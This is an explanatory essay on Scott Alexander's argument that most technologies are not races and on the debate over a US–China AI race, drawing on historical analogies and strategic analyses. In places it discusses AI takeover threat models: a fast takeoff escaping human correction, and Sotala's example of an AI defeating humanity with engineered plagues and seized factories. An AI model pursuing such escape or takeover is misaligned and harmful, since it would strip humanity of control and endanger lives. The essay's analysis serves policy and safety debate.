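# Scott Alexander's "Most Technologies Aren't Races" and the debate over a US–China AI race

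## What the 2023 essay argues

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog is a hub of the rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with the field of AI safety. His short essay there, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, is about the claim that the United States and China are racing to reach advanced AI, and that it matters greatly which gets there first. Alexander thought that many of the people making this claim couldn't justify it, given their other beliefs about AI. Scene Wiki's *Concepts*, an index to the blog's archive, dates the essay to April 5, 2023, a week after the document that set off the debate.

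That document was an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, was then about two weeks old. Critics objected at once, and Meyer (2023) sorted their objections into five kinds in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. The fourth was "Why hand an advantage to China?" Meyer quotes the investor Daniel Petre, who thought there was "no way" the Chinese would stop just because OpenAI and Google had. Fortune (2023) reported that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the same complaint the day after Alexander's essay, saying a pause "will simply benefit China".

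Alexander supposes for the sake of argument that China will carry on regardless, and asks what exactly it would win. The journalist Robert Wright instead disputed the claims about China later that month, in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*. He pointed to draft Chinese rules on AI that were stricter than anything under discussion in the West, and added that a country that rushed AI into use might lose its contest with China by falling into chaos.

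Alexander's argument relies on several concepts. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research even better. In a fast takeoff, this loop takes AI from roughly human level to vastly superhuman within hours, days or weeks. In a slow takeoff, the same change takes years, and people use the intermediate systems along the way. A singularity, as Alexander uses the word, is a period in which AI produces centuries or millennia of technical progress in a few years. A decisive strategic advantage, an idea he relies on without using the phrase, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival permanently.

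### The argument in five steps

1. Being first with an ordinary transformative technology does not bring lasting dominance. Who won the electricity race? Edison, maybe, and Edison got rich, but his descendants do not rule the world and every developed country now has electricity. Alexander finds the same pattern in cars, where Benz and Ford got rich and Toyota came along anyway, and in computers, where the fortunes went to Jobs and Gates while the centre of chip manufacturing ended up in Taiwan. Readers objected that these had been races after all, and within days, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 271*, he granted them part of the point.

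2. Races do matter when a technology is all-or-nothing. His example is nuclear weapons. Once the United States had them, its enemies had only conventional bombs, because there is no slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys half a city. The stealth bomber is his contrast: when the United States built one, its rivals still had planes, which were somewhat worse and somewhat less stealthy. (Even the nuclear monopoly was brief, he notes. It happened to fall at the end of a world war.)

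3. AI is a graded technology, like the stealth bomber, unless there is a fast takeoff. A country two years behind has last generation's model, which is a good deal better than having none. Only a threshold past which AI improves itself without limit would turn AI into an all-or-nothing technology. Then Americans might go to sleep with China six months ahead and wake up to find it in possession of fusion power, nanotechnology and starships.

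4. In a fast takeoff nobody has time to correct the system. Engineers normally make a thing safe by running it, watching it go wrong and repairing the fault before the next version. An AI that rewrites its own code many times in one night skips all the versions they would have learned from. In Alexander's notation it jumps from level N to level N + 1,000,000, with no stop at N + 1. Unless somebody has solved alignment beforehand, whoever starts the process loses control of it, and the builders' nationality makes no difference.

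5. So nobody can consistently say both that alignment is a needless worry, because AI is just another technology, and that delay is unacceptable, because winning the race is vital. If AI is ordinary, the race is not vital, since a country that falls behind "can just steal the tech and catch up". If AI is the kind of thing that makes a race vital, alignment is the first thing to worry about.

Alexander says that "a lot of people want to have it both ways", but he doesn't name any of them. A very close example had already appeared in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with industry funding, said, "The sky is not falling, and Skynet is not on the horizon," then warned against "allowing China to gain an advantage".

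Alexander's argument is nearly perfect against Castro, but it leaves him one reply. Castro was talking about economic and social benefits, and someone who thinks AI is about as important as electricity can also think that six months without progress would lose some of those benefits, and that China might gain part of what was lost. He cannot consistently treat that loss as a catastrophe, though. Alexander's argument therefore challenges the word "vital" but doesn't weaken the ordinary cost-benefit case against a pause. It also removes only one objection to a pause without giving a reason for one, so a reader who thinks AI is an ordinary technology can accept every step and still see no reason to stop.

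The charge of inconsistency also fails to address one version of the China argument. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) sets out reasoning he often hears in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. People who reason this way start from concern about alignment rather than dismissing it. Alexander can answer them with step 4 (if the machine escapes control, nobody gains anything by getting there first), but not with the charge of inconsistency.

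### Which steps are logic and which are fact

Step 5 follows logically from the first four steps. The general rule in step 2, that arriving first matters most when the runner-up has nothing, is close to true by definition, but whether the atomic bomb fits that rule is a historical question. Step 1 is also a historical claim.

Step 3 is mostly an empirical claim, although it looks like a conceptual one. AI models do come in better and worse versions, but the conclusion also requires the gap between versions to be small enough to tolerate and quick enough to close. The existence of better and worse versions guarantees neither. Guns also come in better and worse versions, and the gap between a musket and a machine gun is large. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes a middle case in which AI is "only" as big as the industrial revolution, which was big enough to put countries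 without industry at a severe disadvantage against industrialised opponents. Whether a lead of that kind could be decisive is an empirical question, and the case doesn't obviously fit either of Alexander's two categories, ordinary technology and overnight godhood.

Step 4 is a prediction about engineering. Alexander supports it partly by saying that everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs is a "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in disaster, but that is evidence about his acquaintances more than about AI. One reader offered a serious counterargument in the comments on Astral Codex Ten: an AI that is aligned before it starts improving itself will want to stay aligned and will make sure its successors do too, much as a decent person would refuse a pill that made murder easier. If that is right, humans need to get only one level right instead of debugging every level. Another reader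 was unconvinced, since people change their goals all the time. Even if the first reader is right, I don't think the point rescues the race argument, because it moves all of the difficulty to the period before the takeoff, when a racing developer has the least patience for it.

Another commenter argued from the opposite side that even an AI of modest intelligence, if it has read all of the law, never tires and thinks very fast, "had better be aligned, or we're in trouble". Alignment may therefore matter a great deal even without a takeoff. This is consistent with step 5, which requires only that alignment matters wherever the race matters. But it makes "AI is just another technology" a weaker reason for ignoring alignment than Alexander grants for the sake of argument.

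Alexander was "pretty skeptical" that a fast takeoff would happen while AI development depended so heavily on compute, the processing power of the chips used to train and run models. He doesn't explain why, but presumably even an AI with a brilliant idea for its successor would need chips to build it, and chips take time to make. So in his view the stealth-bomber case was the likely one, and most talk of a race was exaggerated.

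### The race he would allow

Alexander grants one exception. If unaligned AI could destroy humanity once it passes some level of ability, then developers who know how to align it should reach that level before developers who don't care. He would prefer that everyone cooperate in using the solution, and considers a win for "the good guys" second best. The exception applies only to developers who know how to align AI, so it doesn't justify hurrying by an American company that lacks a method.

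In 2023 Alexander called the matter academic, "because nobody knows how to align AIs". This was still true of superintelligence in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning it, in a post quoted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). The exception has still become more important because, according to Vitalik, Alexander now defends letting careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe.

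### Xi, Biden or Zuckerberg

In a long note to the essay, partly in jest, Alexander argues that if a singularity arrives and the AI does obey somebody, it matters much less than people think who that is. He says Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, but nobody could revolt against the master of a singularity, so Xi would have no reason to bother with camps. Joe Biden couldn't overregulate small businesses, because there wouldn't be any. Everything would be so abundant that people would have no reason to quarrel over shares. Some political questions would remain, such as how many children people may create and who gets the nearest star systems, but Alexander is content to leave those to China's National People's Congress, the US constitution or Meta's corporate charter. He concludes that the difference between them is too small to "trade off against the chance we survive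 at all".

Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Without a race, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it survives, each side has a 50% chance of being in charge. Racing cuts the chance of survival to 70% and raises one's own side's chance of being in charge to 80%. If a future under one's own side is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a future under the rival is worth *v*, then restraint is worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) and racing is worth 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*). Racing is better only if *v* is below about 0.62. Alexander in effect puts *v* close to 1, which makes racing a clear mistake. On these numbers, someone who puts *v* at 0.3 should race, even though racing raises the chance of extinction from 20% to 30%.

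The argument therefore depends heavily on *v*, but the case for a high *v* is incomplete because abundance does not protect people from a ruler whom nobody can remove. Fear of revolt is one motive for cruelty, but it is also one of the main restraints on it, and a singularity would remove both the motive and the restraint. Rulers also persecute people out of ideology and revenge. They look after their subjects partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and this ruler would need none of them. Alexander is right that the winner "can just let people enjoy" the utopia, but that doesn't show that the winner will. The questions he says would remain are also more troubling than he makes them sound. One is when people may have children, and whoever decides that, with no court or successor to reverse the decision, would hold a frightening power however many star systems there are.

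Alexander partly acknowledges this. He says the argument holds so long as the ruler is not "actively a sadist", and admits that the clause "is doing a lot of work". He thinks Xi, Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet this condition, and that the people who would not are far from the cutting edge of AI. But the condition seems too weak, since a vindictive or fanatical ruler could ruin many lives without being a sadist. His confidence also rests on a judgement of three particular men, but the power would go to whoever held the office or ran the company at the time, and Biden left office in January 2025.

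People close to the technology don't share his indifference either. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing advanced AI first, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). In China, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, dreads an American company winning. In a blog post translated by Zhang in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), Liu describes a future in which a few companies hold most of the resources and everyone else makes do with weak AI, then invites readers to guess what society would look like if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever.

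These are the opinions of interested parties. The objection about unremovable rulers also supports racing less than it seems to, because an American president or chief executive who controlled a singularity would be as hard to remove as a Chinese one. The objection therefore lowers the value of both futures, and it lowers *v* relative to 1 only if one side's constitution, courts or voters could still bind its leader afterwards. Altman's and Amodei's arguments depend on this being true of the democracies, but Alexander never asks whether it would be.

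## Were electricity, cars, computers and the atomic bomb races?

Alexander's readers objected most to the first step of his argument, that being first with electricity, cars or computers brought nobody lasting dominance. A commenter called Erusian replied that "those were all races" and that the losers suffered for decades. In Erusian's account, Britain won in electricity, with Austria and later Germany chasing it, and the United States won in cars and then in computers. A country that fell behind could lose a war before it caught up, even though every developed country has all three technologies today.

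### American trucks and German horses

Erusian's best example is the car. The United States had an almost unchallenged lead in cars from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included both world wars. By the Second World War the Germans still had more horses than trucks, unlike the Americans. Erusian admitted that this was a vast oversimplification, but thought trucks could have made the difference at several points, for example when Germany lost equipment retreating from Normandy. Erusian added that the Germans who lost the war were not glad of the defeat, even if modern Germans may be.

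Other readers doubted that losing a technology race did much to explain the German army's reliance on horses. One cited the historian Adam Tooze, who attributed this reliance to a general lack of industry and a shortage of oil. Another pointed out that Germany had been short of horses too in the First World War, partly because it couldn't spare the feed. Germany could design trucks but lacked the factories and fuel to run an army on them. Erusian answered that German industry was weak because Germany had lost earlier races. That claim is hard to test, since almost any economic weakness can be called a lost race after the fact.

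The dates also count against the idea that being first was decisive. Karl Benz built his car in Mannheim in 1886, seven years before the first American one, and the United States took a real lead only with Ford's Model T in 1908. Germany still used horses when it later went to war, even though the car was invented there.

Tatu Ahponen, a Finnish reader, thought that the winner of the car race was Germany, whose cars still have a reputation for quality in Europe, and that America had gained most from electricity. Alexander noticed that his two critics disagreed about who had won, and saw no strong argument for either answer.

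### Computers, and copying them

Ahponen's argument about computers is stronger. America's head start still draws European engineers to American companies, and because computers spread ideas, American technology also spreads American politics. For example, people in Finland posted Black Lives Matter squares on Instagram after George Floyd was killed in Minneapolis. Ahponen expected AI to spread its makers' outlook even further. Alexander replied that America owes its computer industry mostly to wealth and good policy. He thought the industry would have ended up in America even if Bolivia had invented the first decade of computer hardware.

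The Soviet Union offers a partial test of this. The BESM-1, which a Moscow institute completed in 1952, was the fastest computer in Europe at the time. But in the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy the System/360, a family of compatible computers that IBM had announced in 1964. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists objected to the decision, which Erusian calls "raising the white flag".

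Factories in the Soviet bloc went on to build more than 15,000 of the copies, but the bloc still fell further behind. Its ministries pursued conflicting aims, it had too little digital storage, and a Western embargo kept it from importing computers on a large scale. Because they used the metric system, Soviet engineers also spaced the pins on their chips 2.5 millimetres apart instead of the Western 2.54, which made the chips unsellable outside the bloc.

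The Soviet Union stole computer technology and still didn't catch up, which counts against Alexander's claim that followers can catch up by stealing. But this doesn't show that being first would have helped, because the Soviets were near the front in 1952 and couldn't turn that position into an industry.

### The missing example

Several readers thought Alexander had left out the most important case. One wrote that the West "won the gunboat race", with devastating results for every other civilisation, and another named the Industrial Revolution, which helped Britain build the largest empire in history. In both cases a lead clearly changed the balance of power, and the change lasted much longer than a badly timed war would.

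There were two good replies. The first is that European empires rested on being ahead in hundreds of things at once, from metallurgy to bookkeeping, so they don't show what a lead in any single technology is worth. This reply is weaker in the case of AI, because a technology that speeds up research in general might produce a similarly broad lead. The second is that most of the peoples whom Europeans colonised didn't know that an industrial revolution was under way until it was too late to copy it, whereas since about 1900 governments have watched each other closely and copied quickly. That is a reason to doubt that the United States and China will repeat the 19th century, but it is less reassuring for countries that can see what is happening and lack the resources to join in.

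Alexander conceded some of this in Astral Codex Ten's next open thread, where he recommended the comments by Erusian, Ahponen and a third reader, Jumpingjacksplash. He now agreed that any technology with military uses is "more than zero a race". He still thought that under most assumptions AI was a race only in the way that stealth aircraft are, and that people who made the race sound like a threat to a country's existence were assuming the stakes of a singularity without including the singularity in their argument.

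### What electricity did for armies

In the same post, Alexander linked to *Engines of Power*, a study that the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe circulated in 2021, when both were at Oxford, and published in 2023. *Engines of Power* treats electricity as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads to most sectors and works through other inventions. Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies change military power differently from the way new weapons do, and they describe three features of the process.

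Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, field telegraphs, radio, and a way to aim and fire a ship's guns from one central position. Few of these look like war-winning inventions. People at the time expected something more spectacular, and magazines predicted destructive electric rays. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", but ten years later warships could hardly operate without it.

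Much of the effect is also indirect, because electricity made factories more productive and factories make weapons. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe attribute such surges to cheap, plentiful electricity, though a war economy with unlimited orders would have built many more planes anyway.

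Finally, the effects of a new technology come late. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but American factories got the full benefit only in the 1920s. Replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor saved very little. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to take advantage of this. Armed forces were slow for similar reasons. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers didn't want people on land giving them orders at sea.

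Ding and Dafoe derive from this their "industrial dependency hypothesis", that a general-purpose technology favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Other political scientists had expected the opposite, that commercial technologies would spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armies. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a dynamo doesn't mean an army has adopted electricity. The same reply works against Alexander's remark that all developed countries have electricity today, because a country can have some electricity decades before it uses it everywhere.

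### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia. Russia was an early and sometimes brilliant user of military electricity. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, Japan sent officers to study at its mine school in 1877, and in 1904 its forces jammed Japanese naval radio. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and bought crucial parts abroad, including high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off imports, Russian industry couldn't make those parts. Russia didn't reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per head until 1930.

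Russia's weakness in communications showed at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. Britain was reading German ciphers and tracking German ships by radio.

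Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia lagged in electricity simply because it was poor or its officers disliked new technology. Submarines arrived at about the same time as electricity and were at least as disruptive, but had few uses outside war. If poverty or conservatism were the whole explanation, Russia should have lagged just as badly in submarines, but it had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes were as good as any foreign ones.

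This is a clever control, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation of general poverty, which would produce much the same pattern. A poor country with a determined government can pay for 18 submarines but not for wiring its whole economy. Electricity also didn't decide the war, since Germany lost even though its factories had electrified about as fast as American ones. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case can't establish a general theory, and theirs is better evidence about who benefits from electricity than about how much the benefit matters.

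Even so, their study supports parts of both sides' arguments. Erusian was right that the losers can suffer for decades, and Alexander was wrong if he meant that a technology stops mattering to the balance of power once everyone can buy it. But the advantage went to countries that used electricity widely, and Russia gained little from its early firsts. David Edgerton (2008), a historian of technology, illustrates the same point in peacetime by quoting a Frenchman of the 1960s who admitted that France had no pasteurised milk, "but we do have Pasteur". He also points out that timelines of technology usually record when something was invented or first used, which makes the past look more like a series of races than it was.

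A popular theory of how countries become powerful has the same ambiguity. The historian Paul Kennedy argued that great powers rise by mastering the key technologies of their day, such as sailing ships, steam power and electricity, as the blog Noahpinion recounts in *China is winning the other tech race*. The theory fits Russia and Britain if mastering a technology means using it well across an economy, but it doesn't fit Benz's Germany if mastering a technology means developing it first.

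Applying their theory to AI, Ding and Dafoe advise armed forces to worry less about star researchers and more about having many competent AI engineers. They calculate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That already looks slow, because Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission, as the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Ding and Dafoe could answer that drones are a single application, like Russia's mines, and that they allowed for technologies now spreading faster than in the past. But AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the adapting that took factory owners and naval officers 40 years.

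### The atomic bomb

Alexander's example of a technology worth racing for is the atomic bomb. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that America's "brief moment of dominance was enough to win World War II". This overstates the bomb's role, because Germany, whose nuclear research had prompted the American project, surrendered in May 1945, more than two months before the first atomic test. There was hardly a race with Germany either, since the German project was a small effort to build a reactor. One reader compared the contest to a 50-kilometre race between a pedestrian and a car.

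Japan was still fighting but had no realistic hope of victory. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9, the Soviet Union declared war on August 8, and Japan announced its surrender on August 15. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to bring about the surrender. Emperor Hirohito cited "a new and most cruel bomb" when he explained the decision to the public, and the Soviet entry into the war when he explained it to the armed forces. The bomb may well have ended the war sooner and spared both sides an invasion, but it didn't change which side won.

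The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted until the Soviet test of August 1949. The United States needed a couple of years to build its first 15 or so bombs, so it had very few for much of that time. The monopoly didn't stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, or Stalin from blockading West Berlin a few months later. One reader credited it with helping America lay the foundations of the post-war Western order. That may be right, but America also had the only large industrial economy the war had left intact, and it is very hard to say how much of its influence came from the bomb.

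To use its monopoly to stop any rival from building a bomb, the United States would have had to threaten or fight another enormous war. Some people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it had a large arsenal, but the government never did. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the United States as an example of how the likely losses can deter a country from exploiting even a decisive advantage.

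The bomb was also less all-or-nothing than Alexander suggests. Ordinary incendiaries could already destroy much of a city. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about as many people as the attack on Hiroshima, though it took hundreds of aircraft instead of one. Nuclear weapons also kept improving. America's first hydrogen device, in 1952, was several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and long-range missiles arrived at the end of the 1950s. The United States kept a large nuclear advantage for years after it lost its monopoly, because the Soviet Union at first had only a few bombs and no reliable way of getting them to American cities.

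This makes it harder to use the bomb as the standard for races that matter. A country either had the bomb or didn't, but what it could do with it depended on numbers, yields and delivery. The bomb is also a good example of catching up by stealing technology, because Soviet spies brought home American secrets. Even without spying, every government knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work and that one country could afford to build it.

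### Stealth aircraft and chip-making machines

One reader pointed out that the stealth bomber is an ironic choice for Alexander's example of a lead that matters little. The F-117, the first American stealth aircraft to enter service, was operational in the 1980s. The first foreign stealth aircraft in useful numbers was China's J-20, which joined its first operational unit in 2018. America's rivals needed more than 30 years to catch up in stealth, a technology that comes in degrees, but only four to catch up with the atomic bomb, which is all-or-nothing. Whether a technology is all-or-nothing is evidently a poor guide to how long a lead in it will last.

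The long American lead in stealth was valuable. F-117s bombed Iraq in 1991, and rivals had to spend heavily on better radars and missiles. But it didn't let the United States dictate terms to Russia or China, both of which had nuclear weapons throughout. This supports Alexander's point that a country can hold a lead for a generation and still not dominate its main rivals. The length of the lead, however, contradicts his suggestion that the follower can simply catch up by stealing the technology.

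Leads in chip-making can also last. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of an AI race, name them and stealth aircraft as the strongest counterexamples to their view that technical knowledge leaks quickly. They attribute the long leads to industrial capacity, huge investment and tacit manufacturing knowledge, which engineers pick up by doing the work and can't fully write down. A spy who copied the blueprints would still need a network of suppliers and years of practice to build either one.

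Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through published papers, public access to the models and researchers who change jobs. This does make the algorithms unusually easy to copy. But the best models also run on enormous numbers of chips that only these machines can make, and the machines are unusually hard to copy.

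## Can a lead in AI be decisive without an overnight jump?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead in military technology was in the Gulf War of 1991, because AI would do decades of weapons research in that time. The coalition destroyed much of the Iraqi army, then the fourth-largest in the world, in 100 hours of ground fighting. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

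The second main objection to Alexander is that a lead in AI could be decisive even without an overnight takeoff. He thought that without one, the runner-up would just have a slightly worse model. But if research speeds up enough, a country with last year's model could be as outmatched as Iraq was against the United States.

### Lead times speed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination", which is far more than the United States gained by defeating Iraq. The leading projects in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next ones, according to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of his chapter on the subject. A faster takeoff turns the same head start into a bigger gap in ability, so a project that starts slightly behind may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.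 Bostrom's argument doesn't require an overnight takeoff. He called a takeoff of months or years "moderate" and one of decades or centuries "slow", according to *Superintelligence 6*, the summary of his previous chapter. The takeoffs called slow in this debate are mostly moderate by his definition.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, starts from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argues that at several points in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. He asks readers to imagine the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910, and points out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead shrinks to between four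 months and three years, and technology companies often lead their rivals by that much.

Kokotajlo argued that a project doesn't have to out-invent the rest of the world to gain a decisive advantage. This was his answer to the common objection that no single project could. A project that uses everything others publish, and publishes nothing itself, can have more ideas than any rival even if it produces only a small share of them. It would need to keep its secrets for a few years at most, and he saw no reason why spies should work 10 or 100 times faster just because researchers did. He put the chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

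An example shows the strength of this argument and its flaw. Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B, a lead worth half a year of progress at today's pace. If A's own AI makes it ten times faster, and B reaches the same speed six months later, the lead grows to five years of progress at today's pace. With a hundredfold speed-up, it grows to fifty years. (Kokotajlo gives 15 to 150 years for a six-month lead, which is three times what his multipliers imply.) But if the speed-up comes from discoveries that both labs can use, they accelerate together, and A's lead is still worth only half a year of progress at today's pace, which B can now cover in days.

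| Pace of progress | A's lead if B speeds up six months later | A's lead if both speed up together |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | Half a year of progress | Half a year of progress, which takes B six months |
| 10 times | 5 years of progress | Half a year of progress, which takes B 18 days |
| 100 times | 50 years of progress | Half a year of progress, which takes B 2 days |

Kokotajlo himself concluded that his "original argument was wrong" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which was online by January 2021. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, although the distance between them grows. But if most of their acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. Likewise, a project that makes only a small part of the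 world's progress would struggle to keep a three-year lead through a slow takeoff. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the research that mattered could probably keep such a lead.

So the multiplication works only if the leader keeps the source of its speed to itself. Even then, in six months B will be where A is now, and if A runs into diminishing returns, B will soon be almost level. In the meantime A has to turn its ideas into weapons, build enough of them and use them. The US Navy took 15 years to adopt radio. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to shorten such delays, but those factories have to be built first. Hacking is the most worrying exception, because it needs hardly any new hardware.

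Christiano is less opposed to the idea of a decisive lead than the sceptics who often cite him suggest. In a guest note to Grace's summary, he argued only that a small team, one with a billion dollars, would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He later told Kokotajlo it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated. For a race between the United States and China, he therefore concedes the main point, that a lead could be decisive without an overnight jump.

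### What a leader would have to overcome

Sotala (2016) argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a small edge in one crucial skill may be decisive if attack is easier than defence. In his example, an AI fighting humanity is very good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics. It releases several plagues, then takes over abandoned factories and rebuilds. This example doesn't transfer well to a contest between governments because, as Sotala points out, countries avoid engineered pandemics for fear that the disease could spread back to them, whereas an AI has no body to infect.

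China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would defeat them. He says better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage warheads, and factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As an early example, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. But at that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would still get through, and they could destroy three cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observes that the United States might well win an all-out war with China today but doesn't start one because it won't risk losing even one major city.

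According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon argued in a 2025 RAND collection that countermeasures could defeat attacks of this kind, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to get round them. The defender has the easier job because it needs to save only a few weapons, while the attacker must find nearly all of them at once and can't rehearse. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems have no network connection for hackers to exploit. A country six months behind would also have very capable AI of its own to help hide its weapons.

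Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be confident that deterrence will hold, but it is at least as strong an objection to a plan to win. A government that can't tell whether its superintelligence will neutralise every Chinese warhead would risk its own cities by relying on it to do so.

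Dominating a country also takes more than defeating its army. Mateusz's *Counter considerations on AI arms races* lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much stronger than its opponents and still didn't get the governments it wanted. (Iraq is a mixed case, since the 2003 invasion removed Saddam Hussein within weeks.) Mateusz distinguishes the claim that some AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States can build it soon enough, and without unacceptable moral harm. Most arguments for racing establish only the first claim. An AI might even be powerful enough to wreck civilisation without giving either side a reliable way to beat the other.

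### The danger of a race worth winning

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence could do this, they say, only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would build their own or interfere before the leader finished. But a government that expected to be at a rival's mercy would have good reason to attack the rival's data centres first. The leader could avoid an attack only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought they could still win. A project of this size would be very hard to hide, and rivals would think they could win only if the race were close.

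The same rapid growth that makes a lead in AI so valuable also gives the builders the least time to learn how to control the AI. An AI that can defeat the Chinese army could presumably defeat the American one, so losing control of it would be a disaster for the winner. Even if the people in charge kept control, they could use it at home, and American democracy might not survive.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that nobody race and races only if it expects the other to, so reliable inspections could keep both from racing. Grace made a similar point in her *Time* essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), which compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They can all get across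 by walking carefully, but one person who sprints may drown everybody.

Whether Katzke and Futerman are right about the kind of dilemma depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but a president who thinks it very unlikely, and doubts that China would dare attack, faces something much closer to a prisoner's dilemma and will want to race.

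Aschenbrenner wants the United States to sprint and then slow down near the end. He expects AI to go from roughly human level to far beyond it in perhaps a few months, which makes him an exception to Alexander's remark that everyone Alexander knows who believes in fast takeoffs is a doomer. He wants a lead of about two years so that the United States can use part of it for safety, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of the takeoff. He says a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. He also thinks a treaty is hopeless while the race is close, since either side could cheat and pull ahead.

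This is the best answer to Alexander's charge of inconsistency, because Aschenbrenner thinks both the race and alignment are vital. A takeoff lasting months would also give developers a few intermediate versions to learn from, so Alexander's claim that they would have no chance to debug anything only partly applies. But a country can't use the same six months for both safety and dominance. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a long lead, and in a close race every country that follows it will be tempted to skip the pause.

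Rendall and colleagues question the plan's other assumptions: that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, that America could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm, and that American leaders would care about safety once they were ahead. They doubt that the Trump administration cares about safety. They are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman about predicting war, since politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over its data centres. But AI is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides could overestimate their own strength. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would make a mistake more likely.

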